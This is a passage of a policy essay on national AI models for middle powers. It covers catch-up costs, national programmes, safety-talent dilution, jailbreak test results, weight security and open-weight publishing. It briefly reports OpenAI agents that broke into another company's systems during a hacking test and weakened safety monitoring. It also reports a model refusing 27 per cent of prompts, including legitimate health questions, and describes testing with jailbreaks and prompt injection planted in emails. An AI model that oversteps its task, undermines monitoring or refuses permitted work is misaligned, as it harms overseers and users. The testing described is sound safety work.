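$$L = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln(g\,k)}$$

With a budget of $1 billion a year, *C* at $24 billion, *g* at 4 and *k* at 10, the lag is about 10 months now and will be about 15 months a year from now. If *k* is 3, the lag grows from 15 months to 22 over the same year. Spending can't quadruple for many more years because the money and electricity would run out, so the lag should eventually grow more slowly. A government that starts in 2027 can't count on that happening soon.

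Distillation helps a developer catch up faster. Epoch AI thinks it could let a developer get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Smaller student models keep less of the teacher's ability. DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly, while one of its larger students scored 62.1 per cent and a much smaller one 33.8. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. A publicly funded laboratory in an allied country could hardly do the same, and in a cut-off it would lose even legitimate access to the teacher. *k* would therefore probably fall when the state most needed its own model.

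### Competing with a free download

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many test results. The difference was 8 points, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider in some fields, such as hacking and cyber defence, where an October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of six to seven months.

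The gap also changes over time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, describes a cycle in which a leading company makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then the others work out how it was done and close in. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks.

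Z.ai's record offers a rough check on the lag formula. The company spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, about a twenty-third of what OpenAI spent in 2024. If frontier spending triples every year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, the formula predicts a lag of 11 months with *k* at 10 and 9 months with *k* at 20. The actual lag was close to that. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on the index in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 scored 150.0. The comparison is imperfect because the periods don't line up exactly, Z.ai may have raised its budget in the meantime, and it may also have trained its models on American models' answers.

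A very good team spending about $600 million a year in total, Z.ai's rate in early 2025, could produce a model that governments can now download for free. A state that starts later, with a less experienced team and a smaller budget, will most likely produce a worse one. This is the central difficulty with a national sub-frontier model, and a bigger budget solves it only if it reaches billions of dollars a year.

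A national model compares better with the alternatives if a government refuses to use Chinese models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 140.8 on the same index, about level with a small OpenAI model from January 2025 and 11 points below Moonshot's best open-weight model of April 2026. Other developers outside China have since published newer models, but several have also closed their models. A national model a year behind the frontier could therefore be worth having for such a government.

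### What national programmes have produced

National programmes have different aims, so the table does not rank them. The funding figures for Japan and India are public commitments, and Mistral is a private company that sells mainly to businesses and governments.

| Programme | Money | Computing power | Model | Measured performance | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 120 billion won ($80 million) of chip time over six months | About 1,000 Nvidia chips per team | One model from each of three teams | 31 to 37 on the Artificial Analysis index | Few public figures |
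| Switzerland (Apertus) | Over 20 million francs in grants, plus supercomputer time | About 4,000 chips | 8 and 70 billion parameters, September 2025 | Close to Meta's Llama 3.1 of July 2024 on general knowledge | Swisscom offers it to companies |
| India (Sarvam) | About $11 million in subsidised chip time | 4,096 chips for six months | 30 and 105 billion parameters, February 2026 | Close to gpt-oss-120b in Sarvam's own tests | Voice assistants for firms and public bodies |
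| Japan (Noetra) | About 1 trillion yen ($6.5 billion) planned over five years | About 27,500 chips planned | Models for robots and industry, in development | None yet | None yet |
| France (Mistral) | Private; raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 | 3,000 chips for one model | Mistral Large 3, December 2025, and later models | Among the stronger open-weight models outside China at release | Paying customers, including the French armed forces |

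South Korea has tested its models most publicly. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the project began in June 2025 and aimed to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading frontier models. In August 2026 the science ministry cut the field to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It dropped the startup Motif Technologies, which had the best benchmark result.

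Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines a range of public tests, while Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). A score of 47 would meet the 95 per cent target only if the best model in the world scored no more than 49. Leading American models had reached the high fifties by that spring. If the index did not change in between, Motif was at about 80 per cent of the frontier and the three surviving teams were at 55 to 65 per cent.

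Motif lost on the rest of the marking scheme. The ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users' ratings, according to the Korean news report *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). Officials called Motif's technology world-class but its model less usable than the others. Choosing on usability is defensible if the purpose is to serve Korean offices, but odd if it is to match OpenAI. None of the four teams got more than 30 of the 40 benchmark points.

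The same report puts state support at about 40 billion won per team for six months, a little under $30 million, provided as rented chips. Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025. Anthropic would use up six months of support for all three Korean teams in less than a day. The Korean companies also spend their own money, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in computing budgets explains most of the gap.

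The government seems to have reached a similar conclusion. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports plans for a separate frontier programme, with a budget of 4.7 trillion won (a little over $3 billion), to begin in March 2027. The existing project is due to pick two finalists in February, and it is unclear how the government will divide the work between the two projects. With *k* at 10, matching today's frontier a year late costs about $2.4 billion, so the new budget would pay for roughly one such model, though the money would have to last beyond that.

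India's Sarvam used much less public money. If the company's own tests are accurate, its larger model was about as good as gpt-oss-120b, which would put it about a year behind the frontier at release. The Indian government has promised around ten times as much public money to BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, as to Sarvam. Sarvam's experience also shows how hard it is to win users. Its previous model, adapted from one of Mistral's, got 23 downloads in its first two days.

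Apertus, the fully open model from Swiss universities, was more than a year behind the best open-weight models when it came out. It was weaker at mathematics and programming than at general knowledge. Germany's SOOFI project received €20 million from the economics ministry to train an open model of about 100 billion parameters on roughly 1,000 chips in Munich.

### Why Galileo's budget is a poor guide

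Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, looks affordable at about €2 a year per person, even with the overruns, and it is as good as GPS, so advocates of national models can reasonably ask why AI should be different.

A satellite that works for 12 years loses about a twelfth of its value each year, but a model loses value much faster. If the cost of matching a model falls by a factor *k* of 10 each year, anyone can match it for a tenth of its original cost after one year and a hundredth after two. GPT-5 was at the frontier in August 2025, and by the following April a ministry could download a model that matched it, so most of what OpenAI spent on GPT-5 bought a lead of a few months. Most of the EU's spending on Galileo since 2007, by contrast, has bought satellites and ground stations that still work.

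Extra users cost Galileo nothing, but they would add to the running costs of a national model. A ministry that budgeted only for training could therefore face a shortfall if many people used the model.

At its current rate, Anthropic would spend the EU's 21-year budget of €19.5 billion in about seven months.

Galileo's engineers also had a clear target, because GPS accuracy improved slowly. Once Europe matched it, the job was largely done. An AI developer that matches the frontier is behind again by the next release. A government should therefore treat a national model as a recurring annual expense and ask how many years of it parliament will fund.

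### The steel mill that the World Bank advised against

Economists would normally advise a middle power to buy AI models rather than build them. The theory of comparative advantage holds that a country gains by making what it can produce at the lowest relative cost and trading for the rest. Most middle powers lack cheap energy, large technology companies and deep capital markets, and the money they spend on training models can't go to something they do better.

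*Against Comparative Advantage* answers with the history of South Korean steel. When the country wanted to build a steel industry, the World Bank judged in 1969 that it was badly placed to compete and should "shift the emphasis from iron and steel to machinery". This was sound reasoning at the time, because the country had almost no iron ore, little capital and a small home market, and its nearest large neighbour had the world's most efficient steelmaker. The American export bank refused a loan for the planned mill at Pohang.

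President Park Chung-hee had the steel mill built anyway. By 1981 the World Bank called the company, POSCO, the world's most efficient producer of steel. By 1985 its costs were lower than Nippon Steel's in Japan and two-thirds lower than US Steel's, and in 1986 it agreed to help modernise an American plant. In 1991 the Bank admitted that it had not expected South Korea to succeed in changing its comparative advantage. The essay concludes that a country's strengths partly depend on what it decides to practise.

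That lesson is right within limits. Skills come from doing the work, and a country that has never trained a large model will find it harder to start in five years' time. The essay's proposal is also more modest than its steel example implies. National laboratories would extend the open-weight frontier and provide a fallback, while access to American models would remain the priority.

But the differences between steel and AI favour the World Bank's side this time:

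- POSCO's rivals helped to build it. Japan paid for much of the first mill through the settlement that followed its colonial rule, and Japanese steelmakers supplied the technology. No frontier developer is offering to teach a foreign state how to compete with it.
- Steelmaking changed slowly. A mill with the best equipment of 1973 could compete for many years, whereas the methods and budgets of AI developers change within one.
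- A latecomer in steel can sell its product at a slightly lower price. Buyers who need the best model, for instance to defend a bank against hackers, will not accept a discount on a worse one.

One famous success is also weak evidence of the odds, because people hold up successes, not failures, as examples to copy. Nigeria made the same kind of bet on changing its comparative advantage when it began building the Ajaokuta steel complex around 1980. It spent billions of dollars on the complex but has never produced steel there on a commercial scale.

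Leicht argues that a government that ignored AI completely would at some point get a shock and change course. One that has put a few hundred million into a national champion, and hears from it that things are going well, can put off that change year after year because admitting the mistake would be embarrassing. In the meantime it may force its own offices to use the champion's weaker product. His example is French civil servants who start each meeting by struggling with an official video service before giving up and making a phone call. He would accept small subsidies, provided the state doesn't push its ministries or companies to buy from the champion.

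South Korea has some protection against this because it tests its teams in public every few months and drops the weakest. The separate frontier programme may be an honest correction or an attempt to avoid one. That should become clearer once the ministry has to say what it expects of the two finalists.

### What else the money could buy

A government with $1 billion a year for AI could give about four million nurses, teachers and officials access to some of the best models in the world at $20 a month each, a common price for a chatbot subscription. The value would depend on how they used it. In a British government trial at the end of 2024, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day with Microsoft's assistant. The Department for Business and Trade also found some time savings in its own trial of the same product, but no solid evidence that people got more done. The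 government would probably have to spend a good part of the billion on training and redesigning procedures.

Computing power protects a country against being cut off by its AI provider, which subscriptions do not. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At that rate, $1 billion buys about 26 megawatts, enough for more than 10,000 of the newest chips, several times as many as Seoul lends its three teams combined. The chips last for years, can run any downloaded model, and could train a national one if developers stopped publishing weights.

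Singh and Sengupta reach a similar view using a planning model. In it, spending on data and computing power raises two scores, because a country needs these resources before it can control any model, while spending directly on models raises only one. They conclude that India should invest in data and computing power together, and they see long-term management of whatever it builds as its weak point.

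British officials considered a publicly funded "BritGPT" and decided that it was not a good use of taxpayers' money, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, whose author was one of them. The government instead paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which researchers have used since 2025.

The strongest reason to keep some training going is that a country that only bought chips and downloaded weights would have few people who know how to train a large model. The Swiss programme shows that this training can be done cheaply. For a few tens of millions of francs and time on a machine its scientists already had, Switzerland got a working model, though not one that could replace Claude or ChatGPT, and a team that has taken a model from raw data to release.

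## Whether more developers means less safety work at each

A national model takes skilled people as well as money, and some of those people might otherwise have worked on making someone else's model safe. That is the starting point of the dilution argument against national models:

1. Few people know how to test, align and secure an advanced model. (Aligning a model means getting it to do what its developers and users intend.)
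2. Every developer has to pay for much of the same safety work, however few users it has.
3. A developer that is behind and under pressure to catch up cuts that work first.
4. Each new developer therefore takes skilled people from the others or does without them.
5. The world ends up with more models, and more of them are poorly tested.

### How many people there are

By a rough estimate, 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other non-technical work. In 2022, the figures were about 300 and 100. These counts depend heavily on who qualifies as a safety researcher, but they are tiny compared with the workforce that builds and sells AI.

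If a developer needs 100 technical researchers to do its safety work properly, 600 researchers could staff at most six developers, and many of the 600 work at universities and non-profits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) already covers nine leading companies, so there would be too few researchers even if no state built its own models.

The supply of technical researchers isn't fixed; it doubled in three years. A Korean engineer who joins a safety team in Seoul would probably not otherwise have moved to San Francisco to work for Anthropic, so national programmes could add people to the field. They could also hire a few experienced leaders away from American companies, but their lower pay makes this difficult and leaves national laboratories short of experts. Nobody appears to have measured how many safety staff national programmes have trained or taken from elsewhere.

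### What every developer has to pay for

Anthropic's preparations for Fable 5 give an idea of the fixed costs. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. After the June order, it began setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks, and offered outside researchers a way to submit the ones they find.

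Little of this gets cheaper with fewer users. A safety programme that costs $50 million a year works out at 10 cents per user for a company with 500 million users, but $10 per user for a national developer with five million.

Developers can share some of the work. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale that would score each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, for how many tasks, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can find it. The American government's testers run some of their tests on Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. A national developer could use the same tools, but it would still have to search its own model for weaknesses and train its own filters, and to repeat both for each new version.

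A weaker model also needs less protection. If it can't find software flaws that other tools miss, its developer has less reason to pay for a night shift to watch for hackers. The fixed cost is therefore most burdensome for a state trying to build a frontier model.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the third step, cutting safety work to catch up. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

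A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Take first the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The price is extra risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance when:

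$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. Safety falls as *n* rises because a team in a race with many others will probably not win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
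|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing their own and their rivals' capabilities makes teams less careful in this case, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

Adding teams does not always raise the risk of disaster. When capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. When μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 8, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 1.6 per cent with five.

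The leading companies' behaviour partly fits the model. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their AI systems approach dangerous limits. Some cited what competitors might do.

### Why a trailing developer is different

A national sub-frontier model breaks several of the racing model's assumptions, and most of these breaks make it less dangerous than the formulas suggest.

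AI companies can largely see one another's capabilities on public leaderboards, so the case where teams know everyone's strength is the most realistic. In that case the leader's safety is:

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

Δ (delta) is the gap between the first team and the second, and *s* again cannot exceed 1. The formula does not include the third team. In the paper, extra teams raise the risk only because each newcomer is as likely as any other team to be strong, so the top two tend to be closer together when there are more teams. A Swiss or Indian model that everyone knows to be a year behind does not change the gap between the top two. An allied project that came close to OpenAI would narrow it, and so would South Korea's planned frontier programme if it succeeded.

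The prize is different too, because the teams in the paper are racing to build the first AI, which will transform the world. A government that wants a fallback gains nothing by finishing first, so it can test its model for longer and release it three months late. Allies should also mind each other's success less than enemies do, and in the paper's model, lower enmity makes every team more careful.

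But politics can bring back competitive pressure. South Korea designed its elimination rounds as a race, and the ministry's marking scheme had no separate marks for safety, though the expert judges may have considered it.

The paper assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice any model that people use can do harm, so the formulas leave out the risk from a national developer that builds its model carelessly, even if it ranks tenth.

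### How late entrants perform

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much tighter limits on advanced AI, had seven experts grade the nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic ranked first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral failed five of the six areas, although the EU regulates AI more strictly than the United States.

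Mistral's result seems to reflect a choice more than a shortage of staff. The company is well funded, and according to the index, its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Elon Musk's xAI also failed, despite having far more money than Mistral. Mistral's public customers, such as the French armed forces, could make better testing a condition of their contracts.

The index grades companies mostly on their policies and disclosures. Several tests have measured how the models themselves respond to harmful requests:

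- NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also covers jailbreaks. The testers sent the DeepSeek and American models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique.
- Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, combined ten harmful requests with 75 jailbreak prompts, which gave 750 attempts on each model. The requests covered topics such as crime, hate speech and self-harm.
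- *IndicSafe* (2026) gave ten models 6,000 prompts each, spread across 12 South Asian languages and written to reflect local culture.
- LG AI Research, one of South Korea's national teams, scored its own models and several others on a safety test that includes Korean sensitivities. Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)* lists the scores.

| Test | Measure | Late entrants | Leading American developers |
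|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Malicious requests answered | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Chae and colleagues | Successful jailbreaks | Models from smaller, mainly domestic companies: 32% to 74% | Llama 3 8B: 16% |
| *IndicSafe* | Unsafe answers | Qwen: 49.5%; Mistral: 45.5% | GPT-4o: 20.7% |
| Wizwand | Safety score out of 100 | LG's EXAONE 4.0: 58; LG's K-EXAONE: 96 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b: 92.5 |

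The first three tests support the dilution argument, but the reasons for the gaps vary. Two of the models that Chae and colleagues tested, one Thai and one Swedish, began as copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Further training on local text undid much of Meta's safety training, and jailbreaks worked on the two models two to three times as often as on the original. Their developers could have avoided this without a large team by testing the models before release and doing another round of safety training. The comparison covered only small models that are now old, and it used a single method of attack.

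LG's safety score rose from 58 to 96 between one model and the next. LG ran the test itself, so there is some doubt about the exact numbers, but a developer that tests for safety can evidently improve quickly.

Z.ai has improved in some ways but not others. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, covers what was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. In another test, the testers planted malicious instructions in emails and documents the model handled as an office assistant, and none of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind succeeded. But the model refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly criminal purpose, and it answered sensitive biology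 questions far more often than American models did.

A company's grade also may not match how its models behave. In *IndicSafe*, xAI's Grok 3 had the highest share of safe answers, 84 per cent. Claude refused 27 per cent of the prompts, and a health worker with a legitimate question might not consider a refusal safe.

### Large safety teams have not made the leaders safe

Concentrating talent in a few companies has not prevented serious failures. In 2026 OpenAI, one of the three companies with most of the talent, disclosed a series of incidents in which its AI agents went beyond what anyone had asked of them. During a hacking test, a large group of agents broke into another company's systems. Other agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

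These failures came from some of the world's most capable models, at a company with a large safety staff. More staff would probably not have prevented them, because safety methods are immature. The best overall grade in the safety index was a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is 4. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe.

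Those who favor having fewer developers can point out that the public knows about OpenAI's incidents because OpenAI looked for them and published them. OpenAI got a B− for sharing information, and Mistral got a D−. A small developer might never notice that its agents had misbehaved, so a lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

That is a fair reply, and it suggests that staff matter most for detection. But it does not justify leaving the work to a few companies. When the leading companies weaken their own pledges, someone outside them needs the skill to check what they are doing.

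### Testing models without building them

Britain chose to develop that skill without training a national model. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards. The United States has a similar institute, CAISI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that such institutes have spread to more countries but that safety work as a whole is not keeping pace with the use of AI.

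An institute like this partly answers the dilution argument, because one team can test many developers' models and spread the fixed cost over all of them. It could also test models for a national developer that couldn't afford its own testers.

Testing depends on access that developers give voluntarily. NIST (2026) says they often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see everything the model can do. This is a lot to ask of a company when the testers work for a foreign government.

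The British institute's access has already proved fragile. The June order made no exception for it, and Anthropic then withheld Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September, from the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that similar American organisations had received the model for testing. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the decision to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. An official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and gave as a reason "Because they're American companies".

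The White House had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The institute had been shut out for about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, too late for its tests to help fix problems before anyone used the model, which is the purpose of testing before release.

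So the institute would probably lose access to the best American models in a cut-off. In September, a request without a legal order was enough to stop its access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more such cases, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes him as saying that a British AI strategy which relies on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious".

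McBride is right about the frontier models, but the institute would keep its staff and tools and could still test any model whose weights it can download. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 this way, on its own servers. In July, one week after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, the two institutes published a joint assessment of it. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

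A country that lost access to American models could therefore still test the open-weight models its companies would probably turn to. Otherwise, in a crisis, its ministries would have to adopt replacements without testing them.

Supporters of a national model can argue that testers learn more from a model they can fully inspect, as the experiment on hidden aims suggests. A downloaded model usually comes without its training data. But British testers can already download a small, fully open model such as Switzerland's Apertus, and a model doesn't need to compete with Claude to be useful for this work.

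### Who a badly made system harms

The dilution argument barely applies to satellite navigation. If Europe had built Galileo badly, it would have hurt European taxpayers and people who relied on its signal. The one serious risk to others was that the signal would overlap with the American military's, and the 2004 agreement removed that risk.

A poorly tested AI model can harm both the people it serves and people in other countries. A benefits office that uses it may wrongly refuse citizens' claims. A criminal abroad can also use it to attack a hospital in a country that had no say in building it, and switching suppliers would not protect the hospital.

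The danger a national model adds for outsiders depends on what else criminals could use. A Thai model with weak refusals adds very little if a stronger open-weight model can do the same tasks. A national frontier model with equally weak refusals could add a great deal, as could one whose weights leaked. The states that would gain the most independence by reaching the frontier would therefore also need the most safety staff.

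## How more developers spread dangerous capabilities

A national developer can contribute to proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more people and governments, even if it trains its model to refuse every harmful request. Spies or criminals may steal the model's weights, the developer may publish them, or a rival government may respond by training its own model.

### More places to steal from

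A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Stolen access is much less serious because the developer can revoke it. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a company document.

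Suppose that each holder of a model's weights has a chance *p* of losing them in a given year, and that one holder's loss makes another's no more likely. Each holder keeps its weights safe with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* holders do with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one theft is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 2 per cent, the chance is about 6 per cent a year with three holders and 26 per cent with 15. Over five years, those chances rise to 26 and 78 per cent. Nobody knows the value of *p*, but while it is small, each new holder adds roughly *p* to the annual chance.

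New holders may also have worse security than existing ones. If a newcomer with a *p* of 10 per cent joins three holders at 2 per cent, the yearly chance of at least one theft rises from 6 to 15 per cent, about as much as if five more holders at 2 per cent had joined. Holders who share software may all be breached through the same flaw, in which case the formula overstates this chance, but a single theft is still enough to spread the capability.

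A model can leak from anyone who has a copy, including a customer who runs it on its own machines. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024 a Mistral model leaked through an employee of one of Mistral's customers.

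### How well developers guard their weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels based on the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Two-step login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on guarded servers, outside security reviews |
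| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to any outside network, eight layers |

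SL4's hardware limits on outgoing data work because the weights of a large model take up terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes more than 11 days to copy out, which gives security staff time to notice. The experts disagreed about whether a developer could impose such limits without hampering its own staff. They also disagreed about how well the upper levels would work, as some thought SL3 would keep out any attacker and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

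RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures such as letting only approved programs run. According to the blogger's account of Anthropic's report, the company designs its protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that exploit newly discovered flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against those insiders and states.

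Security may be improving. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

A national frontier laboratory would face the same foreign intelligence services as the leading developers, with less money and experience. RAND thinks a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, its highest security level, and a state laboratory could get that help more easily than a private company. But the laboratory could lose this advantage by giving copies of its model to every ministry that requested one.

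Some developers outside the United States and China have published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with such policies, including Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, but not Mistral. Most of the policies include rules on protecting model weights. A published policy doesn't prove that a developer's security works, but without one, the developer's government and its allies have no stated commitments to check.

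The know-how for building a good model is harder to secure than the model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. Every national programme trains more people in these methods, which is one of the best reasons to have a programme but also makes the methods harder to contain.

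### Who decides to publish

Dangerous capabilities can spread without theft, because any developer can post its model's weights online and nobody else can undo the decision. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse situations like this, where any one member of a group can act for everybody.

In their model, each of *N* parties has no selfish motives and wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the action's true value *V*, so each party makes an estimate that is correct on average but wrong by a random amount. If *V* is negative, nobody should act, but each party has some chance *p* of mistakenly thinking that *V* is positive. Whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic party, and the chance that at least one party acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for theft.

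The table applies this to developers who each have a similar model that would do more harm than good if published. Net harm is in units of the typical error (one standard deviation) in a developer's estimate of it.

| Developers able to publish | Someone publishes, if the harm is 1 | Someone publishes, if the harm is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 15 | 93% | 29% |

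Extra developers matter most when it is unclear whether a release would be harmful. Few developers will misjudge a release that would clearly be a disaster, though with 15 developers even a small chance of each one misjudging it adds up.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

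Bostrom and colleagues propose that each party be more cautious than it would be alone. The parties can share their evidence first. If they can't, each should imagine that it is the only one in favour and ask whether the action still looks good. When true values and errors are equally spread out, each of two parties should act only if it estimates the action's value at more than 0.54 times the typical error. With four parties, the threshold rises to 1 times the typical error. The opposite mistake, acting too rarely, occurs when any one party can block an action. A jointly built model that needs every partner's consent for release could therefore stay closed when publishing it would do good.

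*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes a concession in the original paper. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their rule, because much progress came from people who acted against the opinion of their time. This is a strong objection to applying the rule to everything, but a weaker one to applying it to model weights, because published weights can't be recalled, while most bad ideas can be abandoned once their harm becomes clear.

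The model's assumptions don't fit AI perfectly either. Developers see the same test results, so their mistakes are less independent than the formula assumes, which lowers the risk. But the model also assumes that developers are disinterested. A government that publishes an AI model gets the credit and the users at home, while much of the harm may fall abroad, so it may publish even if it judges the risk correctly.

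### Why national programmes publish their weights

Many state-backed programmes already publish their model weights. Switzerland's Apertus is fully open, including its training data. The teams in South Korea's national project have put model weights online, as has India's Sarvam, and the Falcon models from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi have been free to download since 2023. Singapore's SEA-LION models are also free to download. They adapt open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026, *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*).

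A state that trails the frontier has reasons to release its models openly. Taxpayers have paid for the model, and open release lets local companies and universities use it without asking permission. The developer gives up little income, since few foreign customers would pay for a model worse than the one they have, and a free download may attract users that a paid service would not. Outsiders can also check an open model for political slant.

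Most of these reasons for open release weaken as the model gets better. A developer could earn a lot of money by keeping a frontier model closed, and releasing it openly could do a lot of damage. But a ministry that has told voters for years that public models belong to the public may find it awkward to stop releasing them. South Korea will face this question if its planned frontier programme succeeds.

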